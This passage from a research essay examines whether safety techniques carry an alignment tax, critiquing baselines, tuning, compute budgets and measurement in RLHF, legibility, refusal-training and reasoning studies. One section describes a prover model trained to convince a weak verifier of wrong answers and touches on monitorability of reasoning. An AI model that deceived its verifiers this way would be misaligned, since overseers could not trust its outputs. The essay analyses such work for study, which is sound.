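*The case for a negative alignment tax* cites the findings of Bai and colleagues as evidence. It uses RLHF, which makes a model's output less toxic, as its main example of a safety technique that even a company interested only in capability would have to adopt. The leading developers all use RLHF, probably more for competitive reasons than out of concern about catastrophe. The essay also points out that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its base version, and argues that the idea of an alignment tax predicts the opposite.

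One commenter objected by describing the missing control, in which the people giving feedback are told to prefer helpful replies and ignore harmlessness. He thought this would probably improve capabilities. Another commenter said that GPT-4's later training taught it to answer requests, which made it more useful and more dangerous, and to decline dangerous requests, which made it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. In the formula above, learning to answer requests contributes to B, and learning to decline dangerous ones contributes to T.

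The first commenter gave an example from his own work, a system that prompts an AI agent to think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will succeed makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether it is ethical takes a little longer, which is a small positive tax. But someone who compared the full system with an agent that made neither check would find a negative tax.

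In their reply, the essayists accepted that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how a developer uses them, and that such techniques have no inherently negative tax. They argued that other techniques inherently improve both, because the gain in capability is integral to how they work. They gave RLHF as the best concrete example, and argued that it does far more to a model's behavior than stop it from using offensive language.

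The distinction is useful, but RLHF is a poor example of it. Bai and colleagues had already run RLHF on helpfulness alone, and people who judged only helpfulness preferred the result. The remark about offensive language also supports the objection, because B is likely to be larger when more of the change comes from something other than harmlessness. Wide adoption shows only that developers prefer RLHF to no RLHF.

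Part of the disagreement is about what to count as alignment. Another commenter observed that a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned. If following instructions counts as the safety component, a control without that training would lack most of the gain, and RLHF would have a negative tax almost by definition. Such a result would not show how much a developer loses by making its model refuse dangerous requests, which is the loss a competitor could avoid.

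Process supervision fits the authors' description better. The same label shows the reward model where a mistake is and records which reasoning a person accepted, so a developer can't separate the two. The essay also cites process supervision, but its main evidence that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1's training rewarded individual steps, and nobody could specify a control for that training without knowing what it contained.

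A further objection was that if a company knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, the extra it spends on the alignment technique is still a tax. The reply was that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but the essay doesn't compare costs for any technique.

### Legible solutions and correct solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems in a way that people could easily check, a property they call legibility. They included a baseline with equivalent training, which started from the same model and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but its reward depended only on the final answer.

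The model trained only for correctness became very accurate but very hard to read. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the starting model's.

In one study of prover-verifier games, training alternated between a verifier and a prover. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in the main experiment. The prover was prompted to be either helpful or sneaky, and it earned reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. After several rounds, the prover was substantially more accurate, and contractors could judge its helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting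 model.

A before-and-after comparison would show a negative tax, since legibility held steady while accuracy rose. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the correctness-only model, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, a tax of 20 points.

Kim and Lee's own experiment makes it possible to calculate the tax both ways. Their starting model, Llama-2-7b-chat, solved only 9.6% of the test problems.

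| Baseline | Accuracy of baseline | Tax of game-trained model (22.3%) | Tax of solver with translator (56.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% | −12.7 points | −47.3 points |
| Model trained for correctness only | 57.0% | +34.7 points | +0.1 points |

Training for correctness alone added 47.4 points (B). Some of that gain may come from learning to put the final answer in the box that the grading program reads. B is large enough to make both checkable methods look like improvements on the starting model, even though one of them loses more than half of the accuracy the model could have had.

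Kirchner and colleagues had suggested adding a translator. They warn that their measured trade-off may be "overly pessimistic" because they required the model's working to serve as its explanation too. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people can check them more easily. Nobody has therefore measured, with human readers, the gain in legibility that came with the 0.1-point tax.

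Even the comparison in Kirchner and colleagues changed more than the reward for legibility. About half of the prover's training was in the sneaky role, where it was rewarded for wrong answers, and the same network also played the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues think this sharing may explain why the helpful role lost accuracy at the end of each round. The reward also penalized any solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average, even if it was correct. They also used different stopping rules for different kinds of training and did not tune every setting for each one. A closer control would keep the sneaky role and the stopping rule, and drop only the verifier's score from the reward. Some of the 20 points might then turn out to be due to training one network to do two opposite things.

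Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a legibility tax across 12 existing open models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions, gave a weaker model the first part of each, and recorded whether it could then reach the right answer. A model's accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve on this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

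This is consistent with a legibility tax but can't establish one. The 12 models differ in size, training data and developer, so none is a control for another. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found an even less regular pattern for monitorability, a related measure of how much an observer can learn from a model's written reasoning. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ability and monitorability rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other subjects. On a model from another family, the correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in code. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model was highly monitorable but performed substantially worse. Correlations that change sign between models and subjects give little support to either a general legibility tax or a general legibility bonus.

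### When the added data lower the score

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a positive tax using the same before-and-after design. It studied reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and found that this ability had come with a loss of safety. One such model, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of dangerous questions, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary model it was made from.

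Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, making five passes over the data. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier project, contains long chains of thought about harmful questions. They measured reasoning with two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500, and with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

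| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The average fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety when safety training comes after reasoning training. The loss with DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance. The loss with SafeChain is less certain because the ten-point drop on AIME24 is only three of 30 problems, although all three benchmark scores fell.

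These results don't show that safety caused the loss, because DirectRefusal trains a model to think briefly and in fixed wording as well as to refuse harmful requests. A model that did the same in mathematics would do badly even if learning to refuse did no harm. After this training, s1.1-32B scored below the ordinary model on all three tests, as one would expect if it had stopped reasoning at length.

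Results for two other reasoning models also suggest that the loss depends on the data. DeepSeek32B lost only 1.0 points on GPQA after SafeChain training but 15.2 after DirectRefusal training. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did little damage because its text came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so its style of reasoning was familiar. SafeChain also made the model only slightly safer, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO32B, lost 8.1 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer, with harmful answers rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

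SafeChain had earlier reported that the same dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues present their finding as a contradiction, but both results could be right for the models each team tested, because the dataset's effect depends on what its examples add to what a particular model already does. A raw language model can learn a lot from almost any set of good answers, as in the experiments at Anthropic. Examples that contain a different style of reasoning, or hardly any reasoning, can do more harm to a specialized reasoning model.

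In this study, the choice of starting point can even reverse the sign of the tax. Compared with the ordinary model, the SafeChain version has a tax of −15.6 points. But that gain came from the reasoning training, and the SafeChain version gives harmful answers almost twice as often as the ordinary model.

Huang and colleagues' main experiments include no control trained on harmless examples. Suitable controls would train on 1,000 harmless questions, with equally short, fixed reasoning and brief answers for DirectRefusal, and with long reasoning from the same source for SafeChain. If the DirectRefusal control lost 25 of the 30.9 points, refusal would account for only about six. Training these controls would have taken little compute, since training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs and training on SafeChain took fifteen.

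## Under-tuned and wrongly measured baselines

A control that gets the same further training can still be a weak baseline. Researchers may try twenty settings for their own method and only one for the control. This unequal tuning leaves the control worse than it could be and produces the error E(tuning). They may also test the control with a prompt or answer format that doesn't suit it, which adds a scoring error by understating its ability.

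### Picking the best of many trials

Suppose researchers try k settings of a method, and no setting is really better than another. The scores still vary, because both training and testing involve chance. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest one exceeds the average by σ × m(k) in expectation, where

m(k) = k × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

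Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z, and the integral runs over all z.

| Trials, k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(k) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

With a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 trials beats a single trial by about 1.9 points on average, and the best of 5 beats it by about 1.2. The error in a comparison is the difference between the two methods' shares of luck:

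E(tuning) = σ × [m(baseline's trials) − m(checkable method's trials)]

Suppose an alignment method and its baseline are equally good, and each one's scores are normally distributed across tuning trials with a standard deviation of 1 point. If we report the best of twenty trials for the alignment method but only a single trial for the baseline, the measured alignment tax will average −1.9 points, even though the true tax is zero. Giving the baseline the best of five trials reduces this error to −0.7 points.

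The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Researchers usually test every setting on the same problems, so an easy set of problems raises all the scores together and gives no setting an advantage. If every pair of trials has correlation ρ, the expected lead shrinks to σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(k). With ρ = 0.75, the best of 20 leads by 0.9 points instead of 1.9.

It also assumes that researchers pick the winner by the same score that they report. They can avoid this by choosing the setting on separate validation problems and then testing it once. Let s be the standard deviation of the real differences between trials, and v that of the noise in the validation scores. The chosen trial is then better than the average one by

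m(k) × s² / √(s² + v²)

If the settings are equally good, s is zero and the advantage disappears. If they differ, with s = 2 and v = 1, the best of 20 is 3.3 points better than a randomly chosen setting. That improvement is real, but a baseline with a single trial can't benefit from it. A validation set therefore removes the luck from tuning, but the comparison is still unfair unless the baseline gets as many trials as the method it is compared with.

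Part of s can come from a lucky training run. The saved model is then really better, but retraining with the same settings would lose the advantage. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds shows how much of the lead comes from the method.

Using the same settings for both methods, as Palandye and colleagues did in their test of process rewards, can still leave the baseline under-tuned. Suppose the baseline scores 60% at a low learning rate and 66% at a high one, while the checkable method scores 64% at the low rate and 62% at the high one. The checkable method leads by 4 points when both use the low rate, but trails by 2 when each uses its own best rate.

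### Untrained models with understated scores

The clearest evidence of wrongly measured baselines comes from reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, where a program checks the final answer and sets the reward. The papers involved don't claim a negative alignment tax, but like many tests of checkable methods, they use small open models, mathematics benchmarks and before-and-after comparisons.

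Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500, Lightman and colleagues' 500-problem test set, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than the random-reward control.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards help because the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that can strengthen habits the model already has. The frequency of one such habit, reasoning in code without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems, or that gains of this kind depend on how strong the model already is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the cause as unresolved. The gains mostly did not appear in two other model families, Llama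 and OLMo2.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including "Spurious Rewards", and compared the reported scores of the untrained models with official figures and standardized tests. In most of the papers, the reported baselines were so low that nobody could tell how much the training had achieved. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in other people's measurements.

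Shao and colleagues used a baseline of 49.4% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a standardized score of 64.3%. The research group of the chip company Graphcore added a warning about this gap of about 15 points to its summary, *Spurious Rewards*. The next table shows how the higher baseline changes the gains if the trained models' scores stay the same. The gains come from an earlier version of Shao and colleagues' abstract, which reported 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers.

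| What earned a reward | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in the right format | 16.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.6 points | 9.7 points |
| A correct answer | 28.8 points | 13.9 points |

Chandak and colleagues list several likely causes of the low baselines: poorly formatted prompts, programs that fail to find the answer in the model's output, sampling temperatures other than the recommended ones, and different limits on output length. (The temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is.) They argue that changing the prompt or temperature requires no training, so training that only achieves the same improvement hasn't taught the model to reason better.

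A reader of the LessWrong version of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* checked the first pair of numbers and found 49% believable, because Alibaba itself had reported 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that Alibaba's figure was for the whole MATH benchmark, and that two other papers had measured about 64% on MATH500. The reader's stronger objection was that they had not run any models, and that a better test might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain intact. They agreed that it would be ideal to test both models the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. The reader concluded that the original papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which is a milder verdict than saying the claims are wrong.

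The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues help settle his objection. They tested three other models that had started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gone through reinforcement learning, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500. Shao and colleagues' model, trained with rewards for correct answers, had scored about 78.5% in their own test. If the better test added 15 points to every model's score, the retested models should have scored above 90%. The better test therefore seems to have raised mainly the untrained model's score, although the training methods differed and the comparison is indirect.

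The untrained model is sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. That is nearly as much as training with random rewards had added. The team reports that its training results hold across several prompts. If so, no single bad prompt produced the whole effect, but the size of the effect still depends on which prompt the baseline gets.

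### One training problem, several baselines

Another of the seven papers shows how many different baselines one model can have. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained each model on a single problem, such as finding the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The following table gives accuracy on MATH500 for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

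| Version of the model | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tested by Wang and colleagues | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Untrained, with four standard examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 59.2% |
| Untrained, tested by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 51.7% | 64.3% |
| Untrained, with the sail problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| Trained on the sail problem | 72.8% | 79.2% |

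The larger model's gain from training is 28.2 points when measured against the first row, but 3.8 points against an untrained model that had the sail problem and a solution in its prompt. The smaller model's gain falls from 36.8 points to 13.8. The prompted model is the fairer baseline because it also has the one example, and training still beats it at both sizes.

When Wang and colleagues investigated the cause, they found that only about 60% of the smaller model's answers had the final result in the box that the grading program looks for. Rewarding the model for producing a readable answer, right or wrong, raised its accuracy to about 65%. Training on their best single problem raised it to 73.6%, so in the published abstract they count only 8.6 of the 37.6 points as improvement beyond format correction.

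The untrained model's format problems went beyond missing answer boxes. A second language model searched its responses for a correct result anywhere in the text and found one in only 35.8% of cases, almost the same share as the grading program found, so the model wasn't writing correct answers in the wrong place. Up to 40% of its responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching a result. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes how training can also turn abstentions into confident answers, and how a model that always answers will be right more often even if it has learned nothing about the subject.

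Methods that train models to write checkable solutions are particularly prone to this error because they often require a fixed layout, such as one step per line and a marked final answer. A raw model that rambles or never finishes will score lower than almost any model trained on such a layout, and the difference can be mistaken for a benefit of checkability. Comparing two trained models, one rewarded for its steps and one for its answers, largely avoids the problem if both have learned the format.

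The limit on output length can also make a baseline misleading. Wang and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes very long solutions. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 71.0% before training and 80.0% after training on the sail problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave the untrained model up to 32,768 tokens, and it scored 84.9%. The trained model might also have improved with a higher limit. But a method that only teaches a model to write shorter solutions will raise its score under a tight limit, because more of its solutions reach an answer before the cutoff.

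Two smaller details in the experiment also favored the trained models. The training software saved them at a higher numerical precision than the original download. Saving the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way before any training raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%, but Wang and colleagues used 36.0% as the baseline. They note that this score is partly random.

They also saved a copy of the model every 20 steps, about 100 over 2,000 steps, and reported the one with the best average on the six test benchmarks. The untrained model's score involved no such selection. The best of 100 independent trials would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but neighboring copies are so similar that the real advantage must be smaller. Some of it is visible after training on the sail problem, where picking the best copy for MATH500 alone, instead of for the average, raises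 the MATH500 score from 72.8% to 74.0%.

### What remains when every model takes the same test

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the trained and untrained models themselves, which Chandak and colleagues could not do. They tuned the sampling settings for each model, used its intended prompt format, and averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The next table shows results for the DeepSeek model and three models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and these tests use 30 problems from each year. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across runs.

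| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of Open-RS1 had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, and these vanished. DeepScaleR's gain survived. Its lead on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points, and the standard error across ten runs of each model is

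√(6.6²/10 + 4.8²/10) ≈ 2.6

so variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. (The calculation leaves out the luck of which 30 problems were on the exam.) Hochlehnert and colleagues judge DeepScaleR the only model in this group with robust improvements across the benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a model with no earlier training in reasoning or following instructions. The three models trained this way from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat it by 12 to 15 points on MATH500. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, higher than all three, but they beat that version on AIME 2024. As with Anthropic's alignment bonus, the size of the gain depends on using a raw model as the baseline.

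The same study measured how much a score can vary when the model stays the same. Changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing the computer cluster shifted them by up to 8. One model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one testing program and 17.7% with another. The paper's text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds, but none in its main results is above 9. Even the lower figures are large. On a 30-problem exam, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

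When scores vary this much between runs, reporting the best of several settings inflates the result. Suppose a team tries eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the temperature makes no real difference. If one run on AIME has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the eleven beats a single run by about 8 points on average. Averaging ten runs at each temperature reduces this gap to about 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, so that an unsuitable default doesn't handicap the baseline. The tuning should use different problems from the final test, or lucky runs will inflate the reported score again.

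### Turning step scores into a solution score

A comparison of reward models has a tuning choice that is easy to overlook, the rule for combining a PRM's step scores. Researchers may take the minimum, so that a solution is as good as its worst step, or multiply the scores, or use only the last one. The rules can favor different solutions, as in this invented example:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
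|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.97 |
| C | 0.50, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.30 | **0.99** |

The last-step rule has some justification. The PRM's score for the final step is based on the whole solution, so a well-trained PRM can account for earlier mistakes. Used this way, a PRM works much like an ORM trained on step labels.

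*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) labels solution steps without human labelers. A language model compares each step with a worked reference solution, explains its judgment, and marks the step right or wrong. Rizvi and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on these labels and compared it with an outcome reward model (ORM) on mathematics, on questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue), and on spatial reasoning (SpaRP). Both reward models judged 20 solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter model. Rizvi and colleagues used the PRM's score for the last step to rate each solution because, in line with earlier findings, this gives better results than the minimum or the product of the step scores.

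The choice between best-of-N and weighted voting, two ways of using the solution scores, reversed the result on two of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ORM, best-of-20 | PRM, best-of-20 | Measured tax | ORM, weighted vote | PRM, weighted vote | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.7% | 80.0% | −0.3 | 79.8% | 80.3% | −0.5 |
| MATH500 | 20.2% | 20.9% | −0.7 | 23.8% | 24.1% | −0.3 |
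| MuSiQue | 33.4% | 34.9% | −1.5 | 34.8% | 32.1% | +2.7 |
| SpaRP | 41.7% | 43.7% | −2.0 | 41.7% | 39.6% | +2.1 |

On MuSiQue, reporting only best-of-20 would show a small negative tax, while reporting only weighted voting would show a positive tax nearly twice as large. When each reward model uses the better of these two options, the scores are 34.8% and 34.9%, practically a tie. The PRM keeps its two-point lead on SpaRP when compared the same way. On MATH500, the gaps are one to four problems, too few to rank the two methods. A plain majority vote scored 23.4% there and beat both reward models under best-of-20.

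Each way of combining scores should count as a separate setting in the tuning budget. With three rules for combining step scores and two ways of choosing an answer, the PRM gets six trials, while the ORM gets two. If the trials were independent and equally good, the four extra trials would give the PRM an expected advantage of 0.7 standard deviations. The true advantage is smaller because all six trials use the same solutions. Rescoring stored solutions takes hardly any compute, so a budget that counts only FLOPs would not account for these trials. A fair comparison would give the ORM four more trials, for example with different learning rates, and select the best setting for each reward model on validation problems.

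The choice made little difference in the large experiment of Lightman and colleagues, but it can decide the outcome where the lead is only one or two points, as in SPARE.

Reinforcement learning adds more choices that can affect a comparison. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure, and that reported gains are often even harder to reproduce than to interpret. If a process reward beats an outcome reward under one algorithm, that shows it is better only under the settings tested.

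### When the new method is the under-tuned one

Defenders of a new method can reply that tuning usually favors the baseline. An established method's default settings reflect years of trials by many teams, while nobody knows the best settings for a new method. Giving each method 20 new trials would still leave the established one ahead, since it starts with hundreds of earlier trials that no paper counts.

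The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues partly support this. Models trained to imitate written solutions improved consistently, including on newer exams. The researchers call this kind of training mature but conclude that reinforcement learning still lacks reliable recipes. If the baseline is trained by imitation and the checkable method by reinforcement learning, the checkable method may well have more room to improve.

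The reply doesn't help when both methods depend on reinforcement learning, as in a comparison of process and outcome rewards, because neither has a mature recipe. It also holds only if the inherited defaults suit the model and task, and the researchers use them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a finished model with recommended settings, yet papers reported its score as about 15 points too low. One simple check is whether the baseline reproduces its best published score under comparable conditions. Another is how each method's best validation score changes with the number of tuning trials. If the baseline's score has leveled off while the new method's is still rising, the new method is probably under-tuned, and the measured tax is too high.

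Experience in another field suggests that weak baselines are the more common problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reports that McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to solve partial differential equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 (79%) reported the numerical methods as weaker than they are, even though those methods have been tuned for decades and are among the most mature baselines in science. This rate can't be applied to alignment research, where nobody has made a similar count. Stoltz and colleagues also describe the analysis by Chandak and colleagues as a failed replication, which is too strong, because the analysis compared published scores and repeated no experiments.

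## Unequal compute when answers are produced

Researchers can tune a baseline well and measure it correctly, but still give it less compute per question than the checkable method. This mistake is easy to make because checking also uses compute. A verifier has to read every candidate solution, and a generative verifier also has to write an argument about each one. A comparison that gives both methods the same number of solutions omits this extra compute, which produces the error E(compute).

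The size of the error depends on how much the missing compute would have raised the baseline's score. A shortfall can lower the result by several points if the score is still rising as the baseline samples more solutions, but even a large shortfall has almost no effect once the score has leveled off.

### What a written check costs

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P FLOPs for each token it writes, so T tokens cost 2PT. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use this to put solutions and checks on one scale. If a solution takes T_S tokens and a check takes T_V, then S solutions with V checks each cost

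2P × (T_S × S + T_V × S × V)

Let λ be the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, so that T_V = λT_S. The total becomes 2P × T_S × S(1 + λV). The factor 2P × T_S is the cost of writing one solution. It is the same for every method that uses the same model, so dropping it leaves the cost in units of one solution:

C = S(1 + λV)

Majority voting has no checks, so V = 0 and C = S. If a verifier generates 32 checks of each solution, each twice as long as the solution, then producing and checking one candidate takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute. Choosing among 16 candidates takes 1,040 units, while a majority vote over 16 takes 16. A majority vote with the same compute would cover 1,040 solutions.

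The formula is approximate. Singhi and colleagues set λ = 2 because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution, but the real ratio may differ. They also count only the tokens a model generates, although a verifier must first read the problem and the solution. This favors the verifier, but not by much when 32 checks of one solution can share a single reading. The compute used to train the verifier is separate.

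### Majority voting with the same budget

Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to check solutions in writing. They also prompted two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, to do this without further training. The model that checked a solution was always the one that wrote it or a fine-tuned copy of that model. They tested the models on 128 random problems from MATH, 64 science questions from GPQA, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams.

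With equal numbers of solutions on MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with a generative verifier running 32 checks per solution beat majority voting, and it could match majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, so matching majority voting this way takes about 16 times as much compute. The researchers then plotted accuracy against total compute and included settings with fewer checks. The verifier still needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat its best score by 3.8 points. Measured as extra compute, as Leike proposed, a factor of 8 is a performance tax of 700%.

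| Model | Test | Compute needed to match majority voting | Gain over its best score | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | Score almost doubled | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | Not stated | 2.5 points | 256× |
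| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |

The pattern is the same in every row, but some of the gains are small for tests of this size. If Singhi and colleagues report gains in percentage points, the 3.8 points on MATH is about five problems, the 2.5 on GPQA is fewer than two, and the 2.5 on AIME is less than one. The verifier also had more chances to do well, because for the small models it was scored at 54 settings (nine numbers of solutions times six numbers of checks) and majority voting at nine, all on the same problems.

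The multiples could shrink as verifiers improve. In a separate comparison, a model prompted to write checks needed up to 16 times as much compute as one fine-tuned to write them to reach the same accuracy. QwQ-32B, the study's only reasoning model, had some of the lowest multiples and resembles current systems more closely than the two small models do.

### Why the order reverses at high budgets

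More samples improve majority voting only up to a limit. With enough samples, the vote settles on the right answer if the model is more likely to produce it than the most common wrong answer, and on that wrong answer if the model is less likely to. Further samples only make that outcome more certain. In the experiments on MATH, majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions.

A verifier can succeed when p is smaller than q, provided that the samples include a right solution and the verifier recognizes it. The chance that N samples include at least one is

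1 − (1 − p)^N

In an invented example, a hard problem has p = 0.1 and q = 0.3. Thirty-two samples contain a correct solution 97% of the time, but a majority vote among them almost never selects it. The verifier's advantage is real in this case, because the baseline could not get the same result with any number of votes.

The results by difficulty fit this explanation. On the hardest level of MATH, the fine-tuned Llama verifier with 32 checks improved on majority voting by up to 30% in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 40% to 52%. The near doubling on AIME 2024 also came on problems much harder than those the verifier was trained on. The performance tax of a generative verifier is therefore positive at low compute budgets and negative at high ones, so a claim about its sign is incomplete without the budget. A company that answers millions of routine questions probably has a low budget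 per question, while a team that wants one difficult proof may have a high one.

The measured tax also depends on how the verifier's compute budget is split between writing solutions and checking them. For the small Llama model on MATH, Singhi and colleagues found that with a compute budget C, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With a budget 100 times larger, the model should write about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often. Fixing the number of checks at 32 per solution wastes compute at low budgets, so a comparison that uses only this setting can overstate the verifier's tax.

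The ceiling on majority voting also supports the best-known claim, from Lightman and colleagues. Their PRM used as much inference compute as the ORM but more than majority voting, because scoring each solution with a GPT-4-sized reward model roughly doubles the compute. With equal compute, majority voting would have used about 3,700 solutions instead of 1,860. If voting had leveled off by 1,860 solutions, as it did for the much smaller Llama model, most of the PRM's 8.6-point lead over voting would remain.

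### Verifiers that only give a score

A discriminative verifier reads a solution once and outputs a number without writing any text, as the ORMs and PRMs of Lightman and colleagues do. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of verifier with a generative one at equal budgets. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the solutions. The discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and was an ORM, since it learned from solutions that a program had graded by their final answers. The generative verifier, Heimdall, started from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the solver.

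| For 32 solutions to one AIME 2025 problem | FLOPs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each with the discriminative verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| Writing two checks of each with Heimdall | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

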